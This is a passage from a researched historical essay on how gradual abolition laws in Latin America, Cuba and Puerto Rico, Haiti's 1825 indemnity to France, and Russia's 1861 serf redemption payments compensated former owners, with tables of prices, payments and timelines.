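Much of that remainder consists of people whose owners freed them. *Transition to Freedom* finds that owners in the southern counties privately freed more than 85 percent of their slaves between 1785 and 1827.

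Douma (2024), in *Sold South?*, makes the fullest attempt to separate these causes, using death rates, census undercounts and the changing ratio of men to women in the Black population. He concludes that owners sold between 1,000 and 5,000 enslaved New Yorkers south, equal to 5 to 25 percent of the state's enslaved population in 1800. This is fewer than some earlier historians suggested. A disproportionate number came from Long Island and Manhattan.

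## Free-womb laws in Latin America and Cuba

Historians call Latin America's gradual abolition laws free-womb laws because, like those in the northern United States, they freed children born after a set date but not their mothers. Chile, Argentina and Colombia passed such laws during their wars of independence from Spain, and Spain and Brazil followed around 1870. In each country, a later law freed everyone still held before the free-womb law would have ended slavery. Owners' compensation under these later laws ranged from 300 pesos a person in Peru to nothing in Brazil.

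### Chile, Argentina and Colombia

Chile's Congress acted first, in October 1811. According to the text in The Free Womb Project's *Chile, 1811*, Congress called slavery contrary to Christianity and humanity but did not free people already enslaved, reasoning that habit and the thought of their children's freedom would make their condition bearable. The children were born free and owed no service. To stop owners from selling women abroad before they gave birth, Congress declared their wombs free everywhere and required notaries to write this into the deeds of sale. Chile had very few slaves, and in 1823 it freed the rest without paying their owners.

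Argentina's 1813 law kept freed children under the control of their mothers' owners until age 16 for girls and 20 for boys (Candioti, *Abolición y post-abolición de la esclavitud en la América Hispana*). Once the children turned two, owners could take them from their mothers and sell them. Owners were also supposed to deposit one peso a month with the police for each child, who would collect the money on becoming free, but *The Abolition of Slavery in the South American Republics* (Sobrevilla Perea 2023) finds that they rarely did.

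Colombia, which then included Venezuela, Ecuador and Panama, passed its free-womb law in July 1821. Children served until 18 in return for food, clothing and education. Congress also set up a fund from inheritance taxes to free some of their parents. Every Christmas, local boards were to use it to buy the freedom of as many people as they could afford. Heirs resisted the taxes, and the boards in Venezuela freed only about 300 people in five years.

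The law also reduced the price of people who were still enslaved. In Venezuela, the top price for a worker without a trade fell from 400 silver pesos to the equivalent of 240, according to Hernández Delfino's *La deuda de la abolición*. He attributes the fall to owners losing ownership of their slaves' future children.

### Longer service for the first freed children

The first children born under Colombia's law would have turned 18 in July 1839, and governments lengthened their service at about that time. Venezuela, independent since 1830, had already raised the age of release to 21 for children born from that year on, and around 1840 it added four years of "apprenticeship" before a young person could leave the owner. What remained of Colombia raised the age to 25 in 1842.

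Peru's law of 1821 held children in service until they were 21, so the first of them would have been free in 1842. At the end of 1839 the government raised the age to 50, so nobody born under the law could finish their service before 1871. Sobrevilla Perea also gives 50 as the age for Venezuela, but Candioti and Hernández Delfino both give 21.

Owners also looked for buyers abroad. In 1847 an attempt to ship 500 people from the Colombian port of Barbacoas to Peru, where owners faced no manumission boards, failed after it became an international incident.

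### Final abolition in the 1850s

Liberals who came to power around 1850 wanted to end slavery but regarded slaves as property that the state had to pay for. Several also needed soldiers. In Uruguay, a government under siege in Montevideo abolished slavery in 1842 so that it could enlist the freed men, and owners claimed 300 pesos for each man the army took.

In Colombia, slaveholders in the Cauca valley rebelled in April 1851 even though President José Hilario López had promised them compensation. Congress passed the abolition law in May, while the fighting continued, and it took effect on 1 January 1852. Owners had to show the manumission boards proof of age and ownership, but the boards could accept other evidence if they believed the claim. The boards paid largely in certificates of public debt. Many owners waited until the last moment to free people, so they received compensation as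 well as the labor.

Venezuela's government had even less money. In 1854, President José Gregorio Monagas faced rebels who were promising abolition. According to a story that Hernández Delfino repeats, when a minister objected that owners had to be paid, the liberal politician Felipe Larrazábal answered that everyone knew the treasury was empty, but "we will recognize the debt." Congress abolished slavery on 24 March, freeing 12,093 slaves and ending the service of 11,285 people born under the free-womb laws.

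The law set prices by age:

| Age | Price in pesos |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 100 |
| 11 | 200 |
| 15 to 39 | 300 |
| 50 | 200 |
| 60 | 50 |
| 64 and over | 0 |

The law set the price of a person with a trade at 400 pesos. The rate was about half for people born under the free-womb laws, who owed only some years of labor. Goldin thought it difficult to say whether owners received full value, because the law rather than the market set the prices. Hernández Delfino's figures suggest that the schedule would have suited owners if the government had paid in cash. He estimates that the slaves freed in 1854 averaged about 46 years old and were losing value every year. José Antonio Páez, a former president, had calculated that an enslaved worker returned 9.3 percent a year, while money lent at interest earned about 12 percent.

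But the government did not pay in cash. The awards came to 4,432,991 pesos, almost as much as the state budget for 1854–55. (Sobrevilla Perea's figure of 443,000 pesos appears to be missing a digit.) Congress earmarked several taxes, including those on liquor, inheritances and official salaries, and the finance ministry estimated that the main ones would raise about 100,000 pesos a year. In 1856 the government converted the awards into bonds at 6 percent. It promised quarterly interest on two-thirds of the total. The rest would start to earn cash interest only as the government paid off the first part. Interest on the first part alone came to about 203,000 pesos a year, and by the end of 1859 the government was about two years behind on it. In 1865 Congress merged the remaining bonds into the general national debt, so owners who had kept their bonds were still waiting for their money eleven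 years after abolition.

Peru could afford to compensate owners because it exported guano, the bird dung that European farmers used as fertilizer. In the civil war of 1854, President José Rufino Echenique offered freedom to slaves who joined his army. His rival Ramón Castilla responded on 3 December by freeing all slaves, with compensation to owners. After Castilla won, his government awarded owners 300 pesos per person, partly in cash and partly in bonds, most of which it redeemed within a few years. Owners claimed compensation for about 25,500 people, at a cost of about 7.65 million pesos. Sobrevilla Perea notes that some of these people were already free or dead.

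Argentina promised compensation in its constitution of 1853 but left the details to a later law. Owners in Corrientes province filed claims and kept pressing them but were never paid. Buenos Aires rejected the constitution, so slavery remained legal there until 1861.

### Brazil's law of 1871

Brazil held about 1.5 million people in slavery when its parliament passed the Rio Branco Law on 28 September 1871. Children born to enslaved women from that day were free, but the mother's owner had to raise them until they were eight. He then had thirty days to choose to hand the child to the government for 600 mil-réis, the currency of the time. Otherwise, he kept the child's labor until the child turned 21.

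The 600 mil-réis came in certificates that paid 6 percent a year and expired after thirty years, so the owner received 36 mil-réis a year but never the 600. Discounted at 6 percent, those payments were worth about 496 mil-réis when the child was eight. An owner could do as well by keeping the child and clearing about 56 mil-réis a year from the child's work over the next thirteen years. An adult hired out in Rio de Janeiro probably earned that much in a few months. Nearly all owners kept the children, and by 1885 they had exchanged little more than a hundred of the more than 400,000 they had registered.

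The law also created an emancipation fund, financed by taxes on slaveholding and slave sales, lotteries and fines. Local boards chose whom to free and paid the owners an appraised price. Owners used the fund to get rid of people who were old, sick or troublesome, often at inflated valuations. The fund freed somewhere between 20,000 and 35,000 people by 1888, about 2 percent of the number enslaved in 1871. Owners freed several times as many privately, often in return for money or further service. The law helped some people gain freedom this way by giving enslaved people the right to keep savings and buy their freedom at an appraised price.

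In 1885 Brazil's parliament freed enslaved people at 60 but required them to work for up to three more years as compensation to the owner. It also set maximum prices for everyone younger, starting at 900 mil-réis for a man under 30, and cut these prices by a growing percentage each year until they reached zero after thirteen years. With this timetable, owners knew exactly how fast they would lose their property and had little reason to expect a better offer.

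### Abolition without payment in 1888

Enslaved people and their allies in Brazil pushed to end slavery sooner than the law required. In 1881 raftsmen in Fortaleza, the capital of the northeastern province of Ceará, refused to ferry enslaved people to ships bound for the southern coffee plantations. Local societies then bought or negotiated people's freedom town by town, and Ceará declared itself free of slavery in March 1884. Amazonas did the same a few months later. Both provinces had relatively few enslaved people left by then, partly because owners had sold so many to the south.

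The decisive change came in São Paulo, where coffee planters still depended on forced labor. From 1886 the lawyer Antônio Bento and his followers sent agents onto plantations to encourage enslaved people to leave and helped them reach the port of Santos, which sheltered runaways. By late 1887 large groups were walking off plantations. Army officers asked the regent, Princess Isabel, not to use soldiers to hunt them. Many planters then freed their workers on condition that they stay for a few more harvests. Others were already replacing them with Italian immigrants, whose passage the provincial government subsidized.

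Princess Isabel signed Brazil's abolition law on 13 May 1888. Its two articles ended slavery and repealed all contrary laws, and it gave owners no compensation. *Compensation as a Driving Force for Abolition* reports that Brazil freed more than 1.5 million people in 1888, but that was the enslaved population at the time of the 1871 law. The last registration, in 1887, counted about 723,000. The 1888 law also released the children born since 1871, who could have been made to serve until age 21. The oldest was sixteen, so none had served the full term.

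Brazil's former slave owners soon asked for compensation. The Baron of Cotegipe, who had been prime minister until two months before abolition, introduced a bill in the Senate to compensate them with government bonds, but it failed. In November 1889 the army overthrew the monarchy, and some former owners hoped that the new republic would be more generous. A year later, the finance minister, Rui Barbosa, rejected a petition to set up a bank that would compensate them. He replied that it would be fairer to compensate the former slaves, if it could be done without burdening the treasury. In December 1890 he ordered the treasury to destroy its records of slaveholding, which owners would have needed to prove their claims. No government compensated the former owners or the former slaves.

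### Cuba: the Moret Law and the patronato

Rebels in eastern Cuba began a war against Spain in 1868 and offered freedom to slaves who joined them. Partly to win those people back, the Spanish parliament passed the Moret Law, named after the colonial minister, in July 1870. It freed children born after it passed, as well as those born since September 1868, for whom the state paid owners 125 pesetas each. The mother's owner could use the children's labor without pay until they were 18, and then had to pay them half a free worker's wage until they were 22. The law also freed people over 60, whom owners had the least reason to keep.

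Cuba had about 363,000 slaves in the late 1860s and about 199,000 in 1877. The peace agreement of 1878 freed those who had fought for the rebels. Those who had stayed on the plantations remained enslaved, and in 1879 many in the east refused to work unless they were freed too.

Spain abolished slavery in name in February 1880 and replaced it with the *patronato*, under which former slaves had to keep working for their former owners for up to eight years. Owners had to feed and clothe them and pay adults over 20 three pesos a month, far below a free worker's wage. From the fifth year, owners had to free a quarter of them each year, starting with the oldest, so that the last would go free in 1888. Spain paid the owners no cash. At the rate it had agreed to pay in Puerto Rico, compensation for Cuba's remaining slaves would have cost about 240 million pesetas, which the government could not afford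 so soon after a ten-year war.

The system shrank faster than Spain had planned because workers could use its rules against owners. Special boards heard their complaints, and an owner who failed to pay the monthly stipend or provide food could lose the right to a worker's labor. Workers could also buy out their remaining years at a price that fell over time. Many owners agreed to release workers early, often in exchange for a payment or a work contract. About 99,600 people were still bound by 1883, and only about 25,000 by 1886.

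Keeping the remaining bound workers was no longer worth much to planters. World sugar prices fell sharply in 1884, and planters had to feed bound workers all year but could dismiss free workers after the harvest. Cuban liberals were also pressing Madrid to end the system. Spain abolished it by royal decree on 7 October 1886, two years ahead of schedule, and paid planters nothing for the lost time.

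### Puerto Rico's money and labor

Spain treated owners in Puerto Rico much better. The island had only about 30,000 slaves, and in 1867 its delegates to an advisory board on colonial reform in Madrid had called for abolition. On 22 March 1873, a few weeks after Spain became a republic, parliament freed all the island's slaves and promised the owners 35 million pesetas. This was the total, or roughly 1,200 pesetas a person, though *Former slaves in Puerto Rico*, an archived web page, gives it as the amount per slave. At the exchange rate of the time, 1,200 pesetas was about £47, nearly twice Britain's average payment of £25.

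Parliament charged the cost to Puerto Rico's budget, so the island's taxpayers, including the freed people, paid for it. Owners received bonds and waited years for much of the money. The freed people also had to sign labor contracts for at least three years. They could sign with their former owner, another employer or the state, so an owner could not count on keeping them, whereas owners in Cuba could under the patronato. The labor was therefore worth less as compensation, but owners in Puerto Rico also had a claim to cash, which owners in Cuba did not.

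### How long each law took

The table counts the years from each free-womb law to the end of slavery and of forced service.

| Place | Free-womb law | Children's service until | Last people freed | Years | Payment at final abolition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 1811 | none | 1823 | 12 | none |
| Argentina | 1813 | 16 or 20 | 1853; Buenos Aires 1861 | 40–48 | promised; unpaid in Corrientes |
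| Colombia | 1821 | 18, later 25 | 1852 | 30 | mostly certificates |
| Venezuela | 1821 | 18, later 21 plus 4 | 1854 | 33 | bonds, interest in arrears |
| Peru | 1821 | 21, later 50 | 1854 | 33 | cash and bonds |
| Puerto Rico | 1870 | 22 | 1876 | 6 | 35 million pesetas and labor |
| Cuba | 1870 | 22 | 1886 | 16 | labor only |
| Brazil | 1871 | 21 | 1888 | 17 | none |

Slavery did not always end when the law said it should. Some owners in Colombia held people past the deadline, and some in Buenos Aires still treated people born free as slaves in the 1860s. But the later laws shortened slavery by decades. Under the Moret Law alone, a Cuban born into slavery in the summer of 1868 would have waited until 1928 to be freed at 60. Under Brazil's 1871 law alone, a girl born into slavery a month before it passed could have had a child in 1911 who owed service until 1932.

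## Haiti's indemnity to France, 1825

Haiti paid compensation to former slave owners after its people had already won their freedom. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, then France's richest colony, rose against their owners in August 1791, and French officials there abolished slavery in 1793. Napoleon later sent an army to restore French control, but the former slaves and their allies defeated it and declared the colony independent as Haiti on 1 January 1804. In 1825 King Charles X of France demanded 150 million francs from Haiti to compensate the colonists it had driven out, and offered to recognize its independence in return.

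### Recognition for sale

No foreign government had recognized Haiti. After the Treaty of Paris in 1814, the European powers still treated it as a rebellious French colony, and France at first hoped to take it back. In 1814 Haiti's president, Alexandre Pétion, first raised the idea of an indemnity, and in 1821 his successor, Jean-Pierre Boyer, offered to pay one in exchange for recognition. *La double dette d'Haïti (1825-2025)* (Ackermann-Koenigs, Bessone and colleagues, 2025), a study by academics for a French foundation on the memory of slavery, reports that the government in Paris, where former colonists had influence, also wanted to make Haiti a protectorate.

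In April 1825 Charles X stopped negotiating and issued an ordinance of three articles, none of which used the name Haiti. The first opened the country's ports to all nations at equal customs duties, except that ships flying the French flag would pay half. The second required the "present inhabitants" of the former colony to pay 150 million francs in five yearly installments, starting on 31 December 1825. The third granted them independence on those conditions.

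Baron de Mackau took the ordinance to Port-au-Prince with orders to impose it by force if necessary. He arrived on 3 July with 14 warships carrying 528 cannons, according to *The double debt of independence*, published by the Haitian foundation FOKAL. Boyer's government objected at first. Mackau hinted that France might adjust the terms, and on 11 July Boyer accepted, while asking for a smaller sum and a trade treaty. He hoped the agreement would unite the country and secure Haitians' title to the land they had taken from the colonists.

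French merchants also wanted a settlement. Lewis (2022), in *A Commercial (Neo)Colony?*, cites their lobbying to explain why French leaders considered recognition at all. The trade article favored these merchants by halving the duty on French cargoes. If Haiti set its duty at 12 percent, it would tax a British cargo at 12 percent and a French one at 6. The Haitian treasury would lose half the duty on every French cargo, just when it needed customs revenue to pay the indemnity.

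### How France arrived at 150 million francs

The French parliament attached a valuation to the law of 30 April 1826, which governed how the money would be shared out. The valuation put the colonists' yearly revenue in 1789 at 48.8 million francs from sugar, 70.3 million from coffee, and 25.5 million from cotton, indigo and other crops. Another 5 million for property in towns brought the total to almost exactly 150 million, so Haiti owed one year of the colony's prewar revenue.

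Ackermann-Koenigs and colleagues describe the same sum as 10 percent of the estimated 1789 value of the lost property. The two descriptions agree if an estate was worth ten times its yearly revenue, the multiple that Stanley applied to British planters' profits in 1833. Since the revenue came from land that enslaved people worked, a valuation based on it covered fields, buildings and people together, and the share of the 150 million that was for each cannot be determined. The New Republic's *The New York Times Corrects Lousy Haiti Coverage* describes the Haitians as paying for their own bodies.

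The indemnity was a tenth of the 1789 value, a smaller share than the 44 percent that British owners received. But British owners still held the people they were paid for, whereas the French colonists had lost theirs three decades earlier. In 1825 a title to a Haitian plantation was worth something only if France might reconquer the island or persuade Haitians to buy the title. If the chance of recovering an estate was below one in ten, the indemnity exceeded the value of the claim, even if one accepts that the colonists had been rightful owners.

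Haiti exported about 30 million francs' worth of goods in 1823, so each installment equaled about a year's exports. Ackermann-Koenigs and colleagues compare the indemnity with the compensation that France voted in the same month for nobles who had lost their land in the Revolution. That compensation cost about 30 francs per French person, while the indemnity cost more than 200 francs per Haitian.

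### The loan, the default and the 1838 reduction

Haiti could not pay the first installment, so it borrowed in Paris. A group of bankers that included Jacques Laffitte lent it 30 million francs at 6 percent but kept 6 million in fees. Haiti received 24 million but owed interest on the full 30 million. That interest came to 1.8 million a year, or 7.5 percent of what Haiti had received, before any principal came due. Haiti also had to find the remaining 6 million of the installment itself. Haitians call the indemnity and this loan together the "double debt."

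By 1827 Haiti had missed the second installment and defaulted on the loan. The bankers did better than the colonists because Laffitte had obtained an illegal French government guarantee. In 1830, as finance minister, he used 4 million francs of public money to honor the guarantee. Members of parliament accused him of exceeding his powers for his own profit, but he received an amnesty in 1832.

Boyer tried to have the rest of the indemnity canceled when Charles X lost his throne in 1830, but the new king, Louis-Philippe, refused. In 1838, after years without payments and a French audit of Haiti's finances, Louis-Philippe agreed to cut the total from 150 million to 90 million francs and to spread the 60 million still outstanding over thirty years. *Compensation as a Driving Force for Abolition* gives a figure of £3.6 million for Haiti, which is the 90 million francs converted at about 25 francs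 to the pound.

The Haitian government raised the money mainly from coffee growers by taxing coffee exports, and in 1826 it adopted a stricter rural code to keep farmers at work. It shipped the payments to France as coins in iron-bound chests, and these shipments regularly set off protests. In 1847 a direct levy on export revenue replaced the shipments, and under Napoleon III French agents worked inside the customs house at Port-au-Prince.

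Ackermann-Koenigs and colleagues give the following totals, which they compiled from *New York Times* data.

| Payment by Haiti | Million francs | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnity, apart from the part covered by the 1825 loan | 66.0 | 1826–1878 |
| Principal, fees and interest on the 1825 loan | 41.1 | 1831–1888 |
| Penalties for late payment on the loan | 5.2 | 1873–1888 |
| Total | 112.3 | |

Haiti thus repaid about 46.3 million francs for the 24 million it had received, so borrowing cost it about 22.3 million. The colonists' share came to 90 million, the 66 million in the table plus the 24 million from the loan.

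Haiti finished paying the indemnity in 1878 and the 1825 loan in 1888, but it had taken on new debt by then. In 1875 it borrowed 36 million francs from the French bank Crédit Industriel et Commercial, partly to clear the indemnity, though most of the money went elsewhere. It borrowed another 50 million in Paris after coffee prices collapsed in the 1890s, and took a loan from the American lender City Bank after the United States invaded in 1915. Haiti made the last payment on this series of loans in 1947, which is why people often say that it paid for its independence until then. Cadalen (2026) gives 1952 instead in *Commission historique franco-haïtienne*, a question he put to the French government as a member of parliament.

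Haiti also slightly overpaid. The Caisse des dépôts et consignations, the French state bank that handled the account, transferred about 2 million francs of undistributed money to the French treasury in 1908 and the last 13,000 in 1924, and none of it went back to Haiti.

### How the colonists shared the money

A commission of former colonists and associates of the king decided who would receive compensation. Applicants had to be French former owners, or their heirs, whose property Haiti had taken under its 1805 constitution, which barred white people from owning land, and they could no longer own anything in Haiti. They had a year to apply if they lived in France and eighteen months if they lived abroad. The commission spent eight years on nearly 20,000 claims and accepted about 12,000.

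Many claimants belonged to powerful families or sat in parliament, and some had acquired their interest in a plantation through marriage or inheritance. The records list 109,190 francs for the count of Vaublanc, an ultraroyalist born in Saint-Domingue. Awards were set at a tenth of a property's 1789 value, which implies that his was worth about 1.1 million francs. Most recipients got modest sums, because several generations of heirs often had to divide an award and pay lawyers out of it. Divided equally among the 12,000 accepted claims, the 90 million francs would have come to 7,500 francs each, spread over half a century.

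The Caisse paid recipients only as money arrived from Haiti. At first they had to collect it in person. In 1840, when most of the original colonists were dead, the Caisse replaced their entries with certificates that anyone could cash, and speculators began to buy them. Some of the later payments therefore went to investors with no connection to Saint-Domingue.

### Estimates of what Haiti lost

In May 2022 *The New York Times* published "The Ransom," a series that traced 64 years of Haitian payments. Its reporters put the total at about $560 million in today's money, as Sabah's *Fransa'nın Haiti tazminatı mercek altında* (2025) recounts. They estimated that if the money had stayed in Haiti, it would have been worth $21 billion to $115 billion to the country, or one to eight times its GDP in 2020.

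The low figure assumes that the money would have grown at the same rate as Haiti's economy over the two centuries, while the high one uses Latin America's average growth rate. If the typical franc left Haiti in 1855, $560 million would have grown to $21 billion by 2020 at 2.2 percent a year, and to $115 billion at 3.3 percent. The newspaper showed its method to fifteen economists and financial historians, and all but one either accepted the $21 billion as plausible or thought it too low.

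The payments are well documented, but the growth estimates depend on what Haitians would have done with the money. Compounding at the economy's growth rate assumes that they would have used it about as productively as the rest of the country's resources. Some of it might have gone to the army or into officials' pockets, as much of the 1875 loan did. Ackermann-Koenigs and colleagues, who regard the indemnity as a grave injustice, also blame Haiti's poverty on its dependence on a few export crops, inequality, civil wars, dictatorship, corruption and foreign interference. However, the $560 million understates the loss because it leaves out the cost of the later loans and the customs revenue that Haiti gave up on French trade. Even the low estimate is therefore a rough guide to the scale of the loss and cannot be verified.

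### A payment that freed nobody

Slavery in Haiti had been over for more than thirty years when Boyer accepted the ordinance, so the payment cannot have hastened emancipation. Haiti bought French recognition and a smaller risk of attack, which had some value to people who remembered that Napoleon had restored slavery in other French colonies in 1802. The payment did not bring general recognition, and the United States did not recognize Haiti until 1862.

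The agreement was also not voluntary. The border states could turn down Lincoln's offer, but Boyer faced a possible attack if he refused to pay, so his signature shows only that he preferred paying to taking that risk. The price reflected France's naval power and Haiti's isolation as well as the value of what the colonists had lost.

Haiti's former slaves and their descendants paid the whole indemnity, along with the bankers' profit, whereas French taxpayers paid for the compensation of 1849.

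### The Franco-Haitian commission

In 2003 President Jean-Bertrand Aristide asked France to return $21.7 billion. A French foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the request, and in January 2004 a committee under the writer Régis Debray called it anachronistic. A group of Haitian intellectuals, including the novelist Dany Laferrière, criticized Aristide's demand as a diversion, though they wanted a discussion of reparations. Aristide fell from power soon afterward. In 2015 President François Hollande appeared to promise that France would settle the debt, then explained that he meant a moral debt.

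President Emmanuel Macron went further on 17 April 2025, the 200th anniversary of the ordinance, when he acknowledged that France had subjected Haiti to "the unjust force of history" and announced a joint commission of historians, led by Yves Saint-Geours for France and Gusti-Klara Gaillard-Pourchet for Haiti. He asked the commission to study two centuries of shared history, including the effects of the indemnity, and to make recommendations to both governments, but he promised no money. Haiti Libre's *Macron takes a small step toward recognizing a moral debt* reproduces his statement in English.

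The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *France and Haiti* (2026) gives December 2026 as the target for those recommendations. In February, Odigène's *Tension and Uncertainty Mark the Work of the CNHRR and Franco-Haitian Commission* (2026) reported that the commission had published nothing and that unequal funding was causing friction between it and Haiti's own committee on reparations. In July, Cadalen complained that the public did not know who else was working on the commission or when it would finish. The commission had still not reported in November, when the Fondation pour la mémoire de l'esclavage's *Toussaint Louverture fait son entrée dans les programmes scolaires français du collège* (2026) described its report as due soon.

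On 3 December 2026 the French National Assembly voted 134 to 0, with 49 abstentions, for a bill to set up a committee that would assess what the French state owes Haiti for the indemnity and study ways of returning it (LCP, *Esclavage*, 2026). A second committee would consider reparations for slavery more broadly. Haiti's government welcomed the vote, but its prime minister, Alix Didier Fils-Aimé, said it could not replace concrete measures (Diario Libre, *Haití aplaude resolución de Asamblea francesa sobre daños derivados de trata*, 2026). The bill still has to pass the Senate and, according to ABC Color's *Diputado de Martinica celebra resolución de propuesta de daños por esclavitud* (2026), creates no right to compensation.

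## Russia, 1861: peasants' redemption payments

Tsar Alexander II freed more than 20 million serfs on Russia's private estates in 1861. Like the Haitians after 1825, the freed people had to compensate their former masters in money. The state paid the lords first, in interest-bearing securities, and recovered the cost from the peasants through redemption payments, annual installments spread over 49 years. Officially these payments were only for land, but in much of the country they probably also compensated lords for losing the peasants' labor.

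### Serfs and slaves

A European serf typically worked part of the time for a lord and part for himself. Lords usually sold serfs together with the land they farmed, so families stayed together (Engerman 2012, *Institutional change*). Russian lords had wider powers. They could buy, sell and lease serfs, and had almost full discretion over how much labor or money each household owed (Markevich and Zhuravskaya 2017, *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*). Markevich and Zhuravskaya describe serfs as the gentry's property, whereas Lynch, in *The Emancipation of the Russian Serfs, 1861*, says serfdom was technically not slavery.

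The main practical difference for emancipation was that serf households already farmed plots of their own. Peasants commonly believed that they belonged to the lord but the land belonged to them. Freeing them without land would have taken away their livelihood.

### Why the state freed serfs with land and charged them

Russia's defeat in the Crimean War (1853–56) persuaded the government that the country had fallen behind its rivals. In 1856 Alexander II told the Moscow nobility that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below. The preface to *Крестьянская реформа в России 1861 года* (Софроненко, 1954), a Soviet collection of the reform statutes, cites counts of 348 peasant disturbances in 1845–54 and 474 in 1855–60.

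When the government freed serfs in the Baltic provinces in 1816–19, it gave them no land, and they became laborers. Its first public plan for the remaining serfs, in November 1857, let peasants buy only their homesteads. Lords would still own the fields, and peasants would use some of them in return for dues or labor. The final law also let peasants buy their fields, with the help of state loans. The Emancipation Manifesto, translated in Russian Life's *Emancipation Edict of Alexander II* (1990), explains that giving peasants fields to use would secure their livelihood and their ability to meet their obligations to the government, which included taxes.

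The Manifesto also promised that nobles would not lose their legal property without "adequate compensation." The war had left the treasury with little money to pay it, and in 1859 the state had closed its special credit lines for the gentry. The reformers therefore used the state's credit to pay the lords and made the peasants responsible for the debt.

### The redemption formula

Officials priced a peasant's allotment by treating the annual money dues he owed for it as a 6 percent return on the land and multiplying them by 16⅔. The state lent the peasants four-fifths of this price if they bought the full allotment, or three-quarters if they bought a reduced one, and paid the loan directly to the lord.

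| For one allotment with dues of 10 rubles a year | Rubles |
|---|---|
| Redemption price (10 ÷ 0.06) | 166.67 |
| State loan, paid to the lord | 133.33 |
| Remainder, owed directly to the lord | 33.33 |
| Peasant's annual payment to the state (6 percent of the loan) | 8.00 |
| Total paid to the state over 49 years | 392.00 |

Of the 6 percent that peasants paid each year, 5 points covered interest, half a point repaid principal and half a point covered administration. Annual payments of 5.5 percent of the original amount pay off a loan at 5 percent interest in 49 years, so the scheme would cover its own costs if the peasants paid on time.

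The peasant's yearly charge fell from 10 rubles to 8 and would eventually end, but he also had to raise the 33.33 rubles. The lord received securities with a face value of 133.33 rubles, which paid 5 percent, or 6.67 rubles a year, instead of the old 10. Many lords received much less, because the state first deducted what they owed its banks. Софроненко reports that by 1859 lords had borrowed about 425 million rubles and pledged more than 65 percent of all serfs as collateral, or about 60 rubles of debt for each male serf pledged. A lord with an average debt would have had about 73 of the 133 rubles left.

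The statutes gave the lord control over the sale. Peasants could buy their homesteads without his consent if they paid the whole price in advance, but they needed his consent to buy fields. The lord could force them to buy the full allotment, but he then gave up a fifth of the price. Lords imposed roughly two-thirds of the contracts in the first two decades. Where the price formula overvalued the land, the other four-fifths could still exceed the land's market value.

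### How the price of freedom entered the price of land

The 1861 laws put no price on the peasant's person, but the redemption formula used dues derived from the payments lords had collected under serfdom. Those payments reflected what a peasant could earn as well as what his land could grow. In the north, many serfs paid their lords out of wages from factories, crafts and trade. Софроненко mentions the weaver Savva Morozov, later a leading manufacturer, who paid his lord 17,000 rubles for his freedom in 1820, more than any farm plot would have justified.

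The highest standard dues, 12 rubles for a full allotment, applied near St. Petersburg, where the soil was poor but wages were high. In most of the black-earth region to the south, where the soil was much better, the standard was 9 rubles.

The scale of dues also raised the price per desyatina (2.7 acres) of small allotments. In the north, the first desyatina accounted for half the dues, the second for a quarter, and all the others together for the last quarter. If a full allotment was four desyatinas and the dues on it were 10 rubles a year, a peasant with only two desyatinas owed 7.50 rubles. His redemption price was 62.50 rubles a desyatina, compared with 41.67 for a neighbor with the full four.

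In 1906 the statistician Aleksei Lositsky compared redemption prices with market prices for land. His figures became the traditional estimate of how much the peasants overpaid.

| Region | Redemption price | Market value, 1854–58 prices | Market value, 1863–72 prices | Excess over 1863–72 value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern provinces, poorer soil | 342 | 155 | 180 | 90% |
| Black-earth provinces | 342 | 219 | 284 | 20% |
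| Western provinces | 183 | 170 | 184 | none |
| Total | 867 | 544 | 648 | 34% |

On these figures, nearly half the price in the north was for something other than land. Peasants in the western provinces paid about the market price because the government cut their charges after the Polish uprising of 1863, hoping to win them away from their mostly Polish lords.

The estimated overcharge depends heavily on the land prices used. At pre-reform prices, the total is 59 percent instead of 34. Lositsky's market values also came from land that was for sale, which may have differed from the manured plots around a village. *Did Russia's Emancipated Serfs Really Pay Too Much for Too Little Land?* (Hoch 2017, first published in 2004) argues that the data and statistical methods behind the standard view are seriously flawed. This criticism is a good reason to distrust any exact percentage. The gap between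 north and south is harder to dismiss, since one would expect it from dues that followed earnings.

### Smaller allotments and years of temporary obligation

The reform also left many peasants with less land to farm. The statutes set a maximum allotment for each district, and a lord could usually take back anything above it. By the traditional estimate, former serfs lost about a fifth of their land this way, and more in the black-earth provinces, though Hoch disputes the evidence for this too. Lords often kept meadows, woods and access to water, which peasants then had to rent.

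Peasants could also accept a free plot a quarter of the maximum size and owe nothing more. Several hundred thousand did, mainly in the south and east, where land was still cheap to rent. Many regretted it when rents rose.

Everyone else entered a period that the Manifesto called temporary obligation, in which peasants were legally free but owed their former lords fixed dues or labor until they signed a buyout contract. Each estate had to draw up a charter by 1863 listing the allotments and dues. Peasants and lords agreed on only about half of these charters, and officials imposed the rest.

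Outside the western provinces, temporary obligation had no end date, and Markevich and Zhuravskaya find that indebted lords had a reason to prolong it. If a lord who owed the bank the full 133.33 rubles in the example sold, he would lose 10 rubles a year in dues and save perhaps 6.67 rubles a year in interest. He would receive no money, because the whole loan would go toward his debt. By 1881, when a new law made the remaining buyouts compulsory, about 15 percent of former serfs had still not signed contracts.

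In most of Russia, the land went to the commune (the village assembly of household heads) rather than to individual families. Commune members were jointly liable for taxes and redemption payments. If one household failed to pay its 8 rubles, its neighbors had to make up the difference, so communes were reluctant to let members leave. About four-fifths of the communes in European Russia could also redistribute land among households.

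The roughly 1.5 million household serfs, such as cooks and coachmen, had no plots and received no land. Under the statutes in Софроненко, they worked for their former owners for two more years in return for their usual upkeep and whatever wage the owner chose. They then went free, and men of working age paid a ruble a year toward the care of elderly, sick and orphaned former servants. Owners received no money for them. If the two years of labor were as profitable as before, the method used earlier for British apprentices would put their worth at about a quarter of the market value of a worker with ten years of work left. Lumen Learning's *The 1861 Emancipation of the Serfs* calls household serfs the group worst affected by the reform.

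### What emancipation did to harvests and health

Emancipation and the land purchases happened at different times, so researchers can estimate their effects separately. In *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (2018), Markevich and Zhuravskaya found that farm productivity, industrial output and peasants' nutrition improved after 1861.

In their 2017 draft, Markevich and Zhuravskaya compared changes in provinces that had many serfs with changes in provinces that had few. In 1858 serfs made up 0.1 percent of the rural population in Arkhangelsk and 83 percent in Mogilev. The rest were mostly peasants on state land or free laborers, whom the 1861 reform did not cover. A good harvest year that raised yields equally everywhere would not affect the comparison. They also allowed each of the 46 provinces its own long-term trend. They measured farm productivity by the grain harvested for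 each unit of seed, with data for 43 separate years, and nutrition by the height of army recruits.

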